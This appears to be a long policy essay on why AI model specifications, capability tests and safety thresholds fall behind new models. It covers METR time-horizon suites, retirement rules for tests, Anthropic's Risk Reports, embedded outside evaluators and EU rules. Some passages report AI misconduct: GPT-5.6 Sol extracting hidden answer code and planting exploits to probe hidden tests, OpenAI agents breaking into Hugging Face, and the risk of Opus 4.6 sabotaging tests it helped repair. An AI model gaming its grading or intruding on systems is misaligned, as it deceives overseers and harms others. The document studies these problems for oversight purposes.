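The best argument for principles as a protection against ageing is that they can cover cases nobody has thought of yet. "Be honest with everyone you deal with", for example, would have covered the phone call. Principles also help when following an instruction literally would defeat its purpose. Clubic describes an example from the new Model Spec in which a user has asked ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should check once and order it if they confirm. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't check.

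But general principles also become outdated, and this is harder to notice. "Act with care" could stay unchanged for ten years while what a model does under that principle changes every time the developer trains a new one. With no edit to the text, outsiders would have no revision to notice or object to. An outdated detailed rule is easier to spot because people can see that it no longer fits what the model does.

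OpenAI argues that models will still need explicit rules when they are much more capable. In mathematics, a more intelligent model can work out the right answer without detailed guidance, but intelligence alone doesn't settle which of two conflicting values should give way. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the public could not debate which requests a model should refuse, and the model would decide. OpenAI also thinks that ambiguity becomes more harmful as models act more independently. These are good reasons to have rules, but the people who write them may still fail to keep up with new abilities.

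Anthropic and OpenAI now both combine rules with principles. Anthropic has kept hard constraints alongside its principles, and OpenAI has organised its rules around five values. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style guidance because it wants answers to suit each user's preferences, language and culture, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Mowshowitz still sees a clear difference, since OpenAI mainly tells a model how to act and Anthropic puts more emphasis on the model's character. He thinks the October revision may have widened that difference.

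How quickly a rule becomes outdated depends on what it assumes. The advice to show working assumed a weakness that training has since removed. A ban on helping to make biological weapons is based on the harm those weapons do, so it remains valid however capable models become. Some rules for agents should last for the same reason. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent booking a business trip to London has to agree limits beforehand, in this case a $4,000 budget and 24 hours to finish, and must not exceed them even if doing so would benefit the user. A more capable agent would probably find more good reasons to exceed its budget, so the limit would matter more.

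Examples can help people and models apply a principle consistently. OpenAI compares them to court rulings that fill in a written constitution. The examples need to cover hard cases, though, and Mowshowitz's main criticism of the October text is that many of its new examples have obvious answers. Easy examples can also make the test less useful if developers write test conversations that resemble them and every model passes.

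### Reasons to leave the text alone

Frequent revision also has drawbacks. A business that builds a product on a model needs to know how the model will behave next month, and users need to know which instructions it will follow. Researchers can't easily compare two models if the rules changed between them. OpenAI wants to be able to revise the Model Spec without turning it into "an unstable moving target".

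Stability also matters for public accountability. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an essay on the first version, argued that publishing a specification lets people see whether the company intended a response and whether it met its own standard. Both are harder to check if the standard keeps changing, especially if a company can revise a rule soon after a model breaks it. Chan warns that pressure to report compliance could also lead developers to write vaguer rules or leave out behaviour they find hard to achieve. A vague specification would look stable and score well on compliance but tell the public less.

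A developer can avoid some of this conflict by keeping its most important rules fixed and revising the others as models change. In October 2026 OpenAI rewrote much of its guidance on context and style but did not change its basic commitments, which it calls red-line principles. It also publishes dated versions of its specification and a list of changes. If it stated which version it had used to train each model, outsiders could tell whether a model that broke a rule had been trained on that rule.

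Even then, the public would know little about models that a company uses only internally. A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* asked OpenAI to be open about the rules for those models too, since a company might give different instructions to a more powerful model it uses for its own research, security or lobbying. Companies often use their newest models internally before release, so a missing rule may first cause harm where outsiders can't see it.

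## Why revision falls behind new models

A company can keep a broadly worded threshold or specification for years, but a test of ability can't measure further improvement once models can do its hardest tasks. A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how long that takes.

### How long a test lasts

One way to measure a task's difficulty is by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Let h be the length, in hours, of the tasks that today's best models complete half the time, and let D be the number of months in which that length doubles. After t months, models will complete half of the tasks that take h × 2^(t/D) hours. If the hardest tasks in a test take H hours, models reach that level after

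t = D × log2(H/h)

months. At that point they still fail about half of the hardest tasks, so the test hasn't saturated, but it has no harder tasks left to show where their ability ends.

Suppose a test's hardest tasks take a person 16 hours, today's models can complete 4-hour tasks, and the length of task they can complete doubles every 4 months. Models will then be able to complete the hardest tasks after two doublings, so the test lasts 8 months. Making the hardest tasks twice as long adds only 4 months. For the test to last two years, its hardest tasks would have to take 256 hours, more than six weeks of full-time work.

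How long a test lasts depends heavily on the doubling time, D. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced this measure, found that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. At that seven-month rate, the same test would last 14 months. The more recent doubling time of four months comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

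The doubling time, D, may also change during the test's life. In an 11-week investigation of AI research at Anthropic in 2026, METR found that scores on the company's capability index had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The index doesn't measure task length, but if D fell from 4 months by the same factor, a test expected to last 8 months would last only about 4.2 months.

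The formula also assumes that the time a task takes humans is a good guide to its difficulty for models. Fithian (2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, though it rose fairly steadily outside that range. The increase in difficulty was therefore much smaller from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but the formula gives 13 months for each because both are tenfold increases in time. A test made of short tasks can become too easy for new models much sooner than the formula predicts.

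ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual variation between people would move METR's estimates of what models can do by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the error affects every task equally, it cancels out of the formula because it multiplies H and h by the same factor. The formula goes wrong if the error grows with task length, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

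A more basic objection is that models do much worse on real work than on tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts of task length greatly overstate what models can do inside companies such as OpenAI and Google, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours. If Naam is right, a test built from messy, realistic work should stay useful longer than one built from tidy problems, though people may have to grade it by hand.

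### METR's suite reaches its limit

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures a model's 50 percent *time horizon*. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the successful attempts. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. To locate that point, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes.

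GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. With D at 4 months and a limit of 16 hours, the formula predicts that the suite will last 11 months, until July 2026. It lasted nine. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The formula assumes smooth progress, but a suite stops being adequate when a particular model reaches its limit, and a strong model can arrive ahead of the trend.

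METR (2026) introduced an enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, on 29 January, and it reached its limit in little more than three months. It still worked for weaker models, but people most needed results for stronger ones.

Cheating then caused the suite to fail in another way. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR found that its horizon estimate depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. Longer tasks would not fix this, because the problem lies in the grading and the test environment.

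METR published its next major update on 20 November, more than six months after the notice. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from public models about abilities relevant to AI research, which its full title describes as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Between the notice and the update, Anthropic released Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

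The open-ended tasks may go out of date more slowly than the long ones. Developers have made models much better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which works best where software can check the answer. This method is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. So the tests that are easiest to grade probably go out of date soonest.

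### What a replacement costs

Even running an existing suite takes METR at least one to two weeks for each model. METR first sets up access to the model, tries it on a small set of practice tasks and chooses a scaffold. It then carries out about 1,000 runs, which should take a day, but in practice the software breaks or tasks need fixing. Several people also have to review the runs that may involve cheating.

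Evaluators also need to measure how long human experts take to complete each task in a new suite, which costs more as tasks get longer. Suppose an evaluator wants 20 new tasks and pays three experts $100 an hour to attempt each one. At 16 hours per task, the attempts take 960 hours and cost $96,000. At 256 hours per task, they take 15,360 hours and cost about $1.5 million, even if every expert succeeds. The evaluator pays 16 times as much for a test that stays useful three times as long, 24 months instead of 8. These figures exclude the cost of designing the tasks and checking that the grading is fair.

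Running the models costs less than paying experts. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of realistic tasks in 11 fields with an eight-hour limit per task. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $51 per task. At the $100 hourly rate in the example above, an expert would cost $800 for eight hours.

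Models also keep improving while the evaluator is working. If a replacement takes B months to build, its useful life is only

D × log2(H/h) − B

months. A suite designed to last 8 months that takes 6 to build will be useful for 2. OpenAI released eight models from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or one about every eight weeks. On that schedule, the new suite would be ready three models late and would serve for about one more.

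Evaluators can revise tests more often if they plan for it. SemiAnalysis intends to update GDPx every three to six months. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it will grow 1.7-fold to 2.8-fold between updates, which is manageable for a test on which the best model scored 12 percent. However, the 14 start-ups that wrote the tasks also sell training data to AI companies, so similar problems could appear in both the test and the training data.

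### Causes with direct evidence

The best-documented cause is a shortage of experts and expert knowledge. The people who do METR's tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human completion times, so it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. It also has too few staff to cover every important model, and in 2026 it listed Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a time horizon. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* likewise says that benchmarks are hard to keep up to date because writing and verifying tasks takes time and money.

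More money may not be enough to keep evaluations of weapons risks up to date. When Anthropic assessed whether Opus 4.6 could help states develop biological weapons, it said it had a limited understanding of who might attempt this, what abilities they would need, and how those abilities translate into risk. It attributed this partly to restrictions on access to information. A developer can't easily write a harder test without knowing which steps are hard for the attacker.

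Deadlines leave testers little time to replace outdated tests. Before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks. METR needs about that long to run its standard suite even when the tasks already exist, and it described the evaluation as preliminary. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that testing every three months kept its staff from improving the tests, and it responded by testing less often.

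METR's longer investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October. After an investigation that long, an evaluator may be writing about a model that the company's researchers have already replaced.

The repair of at least one test was delayed because the company that reported its flaws did not own it. The customer-service test in which Opus 4.5 found loopholes in an airline's rules belongs to Sierra, an AI company. Anthropic reported the loopholes when it released that model, but the public version of the test still did not account for them when Opus 4.6 came out. Anthropic therefore left out the airline results and published only those for shops and telephone companies. This was a product test, so leaving out the faulty part did not harm safety. Repairs to a safety test inside a company could also be delayed if its author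 moves to other work and nobody else is responsible for it, but we can't tell from the airline case how often that happens.

### Causes that are plausible but harder to show

Replacing a test also interrupts the series of comparable scores. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured. METR explained that some models were no longer public, some needed major changes to their scaffolds, and others had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. Anyone who wants to compare scores over a long period therefore has a good reason to keep an old test, but a developer can avoid most of the problem by running both the old and new tests on one or two models.

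Developers may also delay revision because they fear that changing an outdated threshold as a model approaches it would look suspicious. This fear probably explains little of the delay at Anthropic, which changed its thresholds four times between February and July 2026 despite criticism. It may matter more at a company that wants to avoid attention.

Competition probably shortens the time for testing, since a company that delays a model to build better tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that the pressure will grow as models help build their successors, because new models will arrive sooner, leaving less time to check each one. This prediction assumes that developers won't choose to wait. In 2026, several of them supported a voluntary slowdown, which suggests they thought the pace was too fast but did not want to slow down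 alone.

There is firmer evidence that competition keeps useful measurements secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That may be a good reason, even on safety grounds, but other evaluators can't check or reuse measurements they haven't seen.

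Developers can also have other priorities. OpenAI reports that its researchers' documented work on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September 2026, through hiring and transfers, and that the growth sped up after its response to the Hugging Face attack. The figure covers much more than writing tests, but it shows that the company could find more people for safety work within months, so a shortage of staff is partly a result of its own decisions.

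### A model that helped repair its own tests

Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic disclosed this in the system card because a model with harmful goals could use such access to influence how its abilities are measured.

The company thought the risk was small because its training methods were unlikely to produce such goals and it had found no evidence of them in Opus 4.6. Both reasons also appear in its sabotage report. The first doesn't depend on the tests that the model helped repair, though it relies on the company's understanding of its own training. The second is weaker if the model also worked on the tests for harmful goals, since a model that successfully sabotaged them would have hidden the evidence.

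Both reasons concern deliberate sabotage, but ordinary mistakes are more likely. In the CORE-Bench case, faulty grading rejected an answer because it was rounded to two decimal places. A model could introduce an error like that by accident, and a hurried team might miss it. Anthropic warned that as models improve and schedules remain short, staff may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It said it was monitoring this risk and developing ways to reduce it.

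A developer could reduce the risk by having people, or a different company's model, review every change to the grading, and by rerunning an older model to see whether it still gets the same score. Both take time, which Anthropic's team was short of.

### Whether AI help speeds up revision

AI agents can already help with some test maintenance. OpenAI found that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026. They succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that they also completed 43 percent of tasks in building research infrastructure, and that researchers could now try experimental tools in one day instead of several. METR spends much of its one to two weeks on similar work, such as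 restarting failed runs and repairing tasks.

An AI agent's work can look finished and still need substantial correction, so people have to spend some of the time they save on checking it. If an agent completes 43 percent of infrastructure tasks, its users still have to find out which ones. An undetected mistake in a test may also survive for years, because developers rerun the same code on each new model.

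Agents have been less successful at deciding what to test. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. Its summary gives no scores, so some may have come close. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, which suggests that evaluators will still need human graders for some open-ended work. Timing a person on a 16-hour task also still takes about 16 hours, however quickly an agent wrote the task.

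Large gains on individual tasks can therefore shrink over a whole project. In informal polls reported by The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. The company's scores rose only 1.9 times as fast as before. Staff may have overestimated the benefit, but some of the difference probably comes from steps that AI did not speed up.

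The same AI help also makes the next models arrive sooner. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that Anthropic's use of its own AI causes about 80 percent of the speed-up. Take the suite that lasts 8 months and takes 6 to build, and suppose that half of the building time goes on software and half on design and human attempts. If AI makes the software work four times as fast, the total falls to 3.75 months. But if faster progress also cuts the suite's life to 4.2 months, the time left to use it once it is built falls from 2 months to about two weeks. Even though they build faster, the evaluators can avoid a gap only by starting on the next suite while the old one still works.

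## Rules, reviews and laws that could force revision

A developer can easily put off work on its next test while the current one is still useful, because it can usually release its next model anyway. Delaying would be harder if the release depended on that work or if someone outside the company could insist on it.

### A retirement rule for a hacking test

A *retirement rule* sets in advance when a developer must stop using a test as evidence for release decisions. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers decide from the start how they will revise, expand or retire a benchmark once the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable. That condition suits benchmarks that rank models, but a safety test needs a different one because it can still rule out danger when the leading models score alike. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026,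 contains no retirement rule.

Suppose a developer uses a hacking test with 200 tasks to argue that its models are below a capability threshold. Its staff find that 20 of the tasks reject every correct solution, so the highest possible score is 180. The developer decides in advance to stop using the test as evidence for release once a model passes 80 percent of the test's range, which is 144 tasks here. In general, the cutoff is f + 0.8(c − f), where f is the score a model would get with no relevant ability and c is the highest score the test can register. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model that only guesses scores about 25 percent, so the cutoff would be 85 percent.

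Suppose a model solves 110 tasks in January and the test stays in use, but its successor solves 150 in April. Under the rule, the developer may then no longer cite the test as evidence that a model is safe, and the next release has to wait until someone has validated a replacement test. The rule should make clear that "the next release" includes the successor itself, because otherwise the developer could release the model that exhausted the test.

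To validate the replacement test, people who did not write the tasks could solve a sample of them, read some of the models' failed attempts, and check that two older models score in the expected order. They would also need to estimate what a model at the threshold would score, because without that estimate a low score can't rule out that a model has reached the threshold.

The main drawback is delay. If the replacement takes six months to build and the developer releases a model every eight weeks, as OpenAI did between August 2025 and September 2026, the rule holds up about three releases. The developer can reduce the delay by setting a second, lower mark at which work on the replacement has to begin. If scores rise by 5 percent of the range each month, this mark should be at 50 percent. But OpenAI's capture-the-flag score rose 49 points in three months in 2025. At that rate, scores would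 rise 98 points in the six months it takes to build the replacement, so the developer would have to nearly finish the replacement before it started using the first test.

A developer could also avoid waiting by treating the model as though it had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. This helps only if the stronger safeguards already exist. If the company hasn't built the security that the next level requires, a strict rule would stop the release.

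### Under-testing and needlessly hard tests

A retirement rule gives the developer a reason to test less thoroughly, because a lower score keeps the old test in use. Suppose a model has a 40 percent chance of solving each task on any one attempt. It will solve about 78 percent of the tasks with three attempts at each and 87 percent with four. If the rule retires the test at a score between those two, the developer can keep using it by allowing only three attempts. The rule therefore has to fix the number of attempts beforehand and require a scaffold as good as any the developer uses elsewhere. It should also count any higher score that an outside tester gets by credible means.

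The rule must also not let the developer dismiss bad results. A test that can no longer show that a model is safe may still show that it is dangerous, for example if the model breaks into a realistic copy of a well-protected network. Once a test is retired, the developer should not be allowed to cite it as evidence that a model is safe, but should still have to explain an alarming result.

The easiest way to avoid retiring tests is to make them extremely hard. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, pass on advice from Ofir Press, who created the coding benchmark SWE-bench. They consider a benchmark "already dead" if the best model scores 80 percent at release, and recommend that leading models start between 0.1 and 10 percent. Press has also suggested questions so hard that models would still score zero after becoming three times as good.

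This advice is sensible for measuring progress, but it can make a rule-out evaluation almost useless. The developer in the earlier example saw a 10 percent chance that a new model was dangerous. If the new test is so hard that only a fifth of dangerous models pass and no harmless ones do, then out of 1,000 such models, 80 dangerous ones and 900 harmless ones would fail. The developer could publish low scores on a test with plenty of headroom, but a model that failed would still have an 8.2 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with 0.6 percent on the original test.

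A minimum headroom rule therefore needs two parts. It could require that the best current model score below half of the test's range, and that a model at the threshold be expected to score well above half. There may be no model at the threshold to test, so the second part would depend on experts who can do the dangerous work themselves. Anthropic set many of its autonomy marks this way.

The 80 percent mark doesn't work for tests of good behaviour, because developers want scores near 100 and the mark would immediately retire nearly all of OpenAI's content tests. A better rule would consider how large a problem the test could have missed. OpenAI's extremism scores are consistent with a set of 53 conversations. A model that behaves well in all 53 could still have a true failure rate as high as about 5.5 percent (at that rate, it would have a 5 percent chance of getting through all of them without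 a failure). A developer concerned about failures in one conversation in a thousand would need about 3,000 conversations, or a set chosen to be much harder than ordinary use. The developer would also need attacks written after the model's training, since a model scored 100 percent on OpenAI's Connectors test with data from the same source as its training data.

### Expiry dates for thresholds and specifications

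Thresholds and specifications have no scores, so a rule for retiring them has to use a date or some other condition. A 12-month expiry date, for instance, would require the company to reaffirm or change the text by then and publish its reasons. Anyone could check whether it had. But the deadline would stay the same however much the models changed, and at OpenAI's recent pace, about six would come out in that time.

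A condition for revision can be tied more closely to the models. In a summer 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic argued that its findings about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Under such a condition, the findings stop applying as soon as a model falls outside the scope, even if they are only a month old. The weakness is that the company usually decides whether a model is still within the scope.

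In either case, if an expired threshold stopped applying, a company could escape it by doing nothing. It would be safer to keep the old threshold in force and block the release of any more capable model until the company had finished its review. A board or trustee could hold the power to block releases, since the people responsible for a release would be tempted to grant themselves extensions.

A company could still evade the rule by approving the same text every year without reconsidering it. This would be harder if reviewers had to record which new abilities they had considered and which test results would now count as crossing the threshold. For a specification, reviewers could look at complaints and records of new uses, and list any cases it didn't cover.

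OpenAI went eight months without updating its Model Spec, until August 2026. An expiry date might have shortened that gap. A six-month limit would have forced a review by mid-June, a few weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The reviewers might not have foreseen that a model could do real damage while treating its surroundings as a simulation, but they would have had to consider what the newer agents could do.

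Expiry dates would be more disruptive for models already in service. When a specification expires, a model trained on it doesn't change, so the company would have to retrain it, withdraw it or get an exemption. Some people prefer older models or have built products on them, and the company would need a better reason to withdraw one than outdated style guidance. Expiry dates should probably apply only to the parts of a specification that matter for safety.

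Some evidence suggests that commitments with deadlines can get work done. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters by 1 January 2027. The method had to match everything found by the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of its bounties. But Anthropic judged its own success, and if it had missed the deadline, it would only have had to report this.

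### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's policy has required regular Risk Reports since February 2026. Version 3.4 requires one every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released by a cutoff date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that pose significantly more risk of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports, including any that do large-scale research with full autonomy.

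In each report, Anthropic must describe the dangers it considered, the tests it ran on each model, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. It must state whether it thinks its models have crossed the policy's thresholds and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. It must also discuss any important changes in its safeguards since the previous report. If an internal model poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any the company has publicly analysed, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days instead of waiting for the next report.

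The duty to look back has already had an effect. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the company then downgraded the verdict it had reached in February. A system card for a single new model might not have covered this, because the problem concerned how the company used its models rather than what any of them could do.

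Risk Reports do less to keep tests up to date. Anthropic has promised to put significant effort into investigating the case that its models are dangerous, but its policy doesn't require tests to have any headroom. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with noticeably less confidence. It also raised its risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

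Anthropic can also miss the requirements without legal penalty, since the policy is voluntary. Staff can report violations anonymously, and about once a year an outside firm checks whether the company has followed its main procedures. The check expressly excludes the quality of the conclusions, so Anthropic could pass with a report that was published on time but contained only saturated tests.

### When Anthropic must bring in outside reviewers

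The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report both covers a model that Anthropic believes has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and, in its public version, omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time. It had not requested one for the August report, according to Mowshowitz, who thought it should at least for the next one.

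If the requirement applies, the reviewers must receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with redactions only for legal reasons. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess the company's reasoning, note any disagreements with it, and judge whether the company was right to withhold what it did. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to accept their findings or to delay a release until it has responded to them.

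The company also controls the first condition, because it decides whether its models have met a threshold that it has had trouble defining. One way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to be at least twice as fast as expected without AI and at least twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI began to help. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reported. The estimate is just below a doubling, but the interval extends well above it. AI may also have contributed to the earlier rate, in which case the comparison understates its effect.

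Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' findings that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her and agrees that the acceleration is real. A company that looked only at the central estimate could conclude that it had not crossed the threshold, and the policy includes no guidance for cases where the range of uncertainty covers both possibilities. It could, for example, require outside review as soon as the company can't rule out a crossing. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra, tightening its controls before it was sure.

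Williams and Freund criticise these narrow conditions and worry that Anthropic would still mostly judge itself. Anthropic has argued that no well-established organisations do this kind of review. Williams and Freund reply that a firm commitment to work with reviewers would help such organisations develop, because they would know their services were wanted.

### What METR's reviews changed

Anthropic has invited more outside review than its policy requires. In its review of the February report, METR found that even with the two corrections it expected, the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The review came out in May 2026, three months after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, so it could not affect the decision to release the model.

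METR published two further reviews for the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions.

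METR published the other review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on 5 November, after investigating the company's research with much greater access. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. This disagreement is more useful than the one in May because the company's policy depends on that threshold.

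The review also came late, nearly four months after 15 July, and in that time Anthropic had finished training at least two newer internal models. A review this thorough takes time, and it can still improve the next report. But to affect the decision about a particular model, the reviewers would have to start before the company finishes its own assessment.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on the company's compliance with its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended Anthropic's heavy redactions of METR's wider investigation but accepted that they made the investigation harder for others to check. The public has to rely on METR's judgement of evidence that other outsiders can't see.

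### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI has promised something similar, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a White House agreement that includes independent evaluation.

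Anthropic began giving METR access to its models in October, starting with six people. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may talk to them much as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk. The six may not see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture.

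This team can publish without permission, unlike the reviewers of October's misalignment review. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The team could therefore publish a finding that Anthropic was relying on a saturated test, perhaps before the release. Reviewers who start from a finished report can't do this, because the company has already chosen its tests.

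Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise (including an understanding of how tests can mislead), enough access and the freedom to publish, and should have no shares in the company they assess. So far only METR has the highest level of access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes two lower levels. Evaluators at the middle level get more information than usual and can publish without permission, while those at the lowest level do narrower work and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio is at the lowest level. This is unfortunate because biology is one of the fields in which Anthropic has kept older tests longest, and the need for approval could prevent the specialists who know most about those tests from publishing criticism.

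Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices. METR can only publish its findings and hope that the company, its customers or a government will act. It can't require Anthropic to retire a test or rewrite a specification, and because Anthropic grants the access voluntarily, the team will need the company's cooperation to keep working there.

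### OpenAI's safety-case proposal

OpenAI has proposed that developers should need a *safety case* to continue a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers use them for systems such as nuclear plants and aircraft. Anthropic's old policy would have required a similar affirmative case at AI R&D-4, but OpenAI's requirement would apply before the model was finished.

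The proposal's main advantage is its timing. A rule that applies only to releases doesn't cover a company's internal use of a model, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 occurred during tests. Training would stop if the developer couldn't make its case, so the developer would have a strong reason to prepare good evidence in advance. An outdated test would also be easier to notice in a safety case than in a long table of results, because the developer would have to explain how the test supported its argument.

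Nobody can test the finished model's abilities partway through training, so the developer has to forecast them from earlier versions. These forecasts are least reliable when a new training method causes a sudden improvement. A developer could also try to avoid the requirement by dividing its work into several smaller runs or arguing that a run was not a frontier run.

The proposal would do the most good if someone other than the developer had to accept the safety case. Otherwise, the developer could base the case on the same outdated tests and then approve it itself. Anthropic's policy makes a related recommendation for the whole industry, that outside bodies should decide which companies must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. Anthropic has not committed to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

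### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar note that the Act leaves companies to work out what this means in practice. They see a reason for the vagueness, since specific tests written into law would soon become obsolete.

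The voluntary Code of Practice by Samwald and colleagues is much more specific. A company that has signed it must assess, at least every 12 months, whether its safety framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. The assessment must happen sooner if the company has reasonable grounds to think the framework no longer works, for example because a model's abilities have changed substantially or a serious incident has occurred. The company must make any changes the assessment shows are needed without undue delay, and include a changelog explaining how and why the text changed. It must also give the EU's AI Office the updated framework within five business days of confirming it.

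The code also requires a report on each model, in which the developer has to justify why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer has to update the report. This is the closest any of these laws and codes comes to an expiry condition. For example, a developer could state that its argument about hacking depends on models scoring below 50 percent on a particular test, and it would then have to update the report if a model scored higher.

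A developer may also have to update its report when developments seriously undermine the validity of its evaluations or substantially improve the available methods. It might therefore have to reassess a model after learning that its test rejected correct solutions or that a much better test had come out. It normally has to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model hasn't changed or is about to be replaced by a more capable one. If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it has to update the report before releasing the changed version.

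The European rules require tests to be informative, at least in principle, because a saturated test is hard to defend as state of the art. The developer still first judges whether its tests are good enough and whether a change is serious enough to matter. The AI Office can question that judgement, and the European Commission can fine a company that breaches the Act up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that doesn't sign the code has to show in some other way that it complies.

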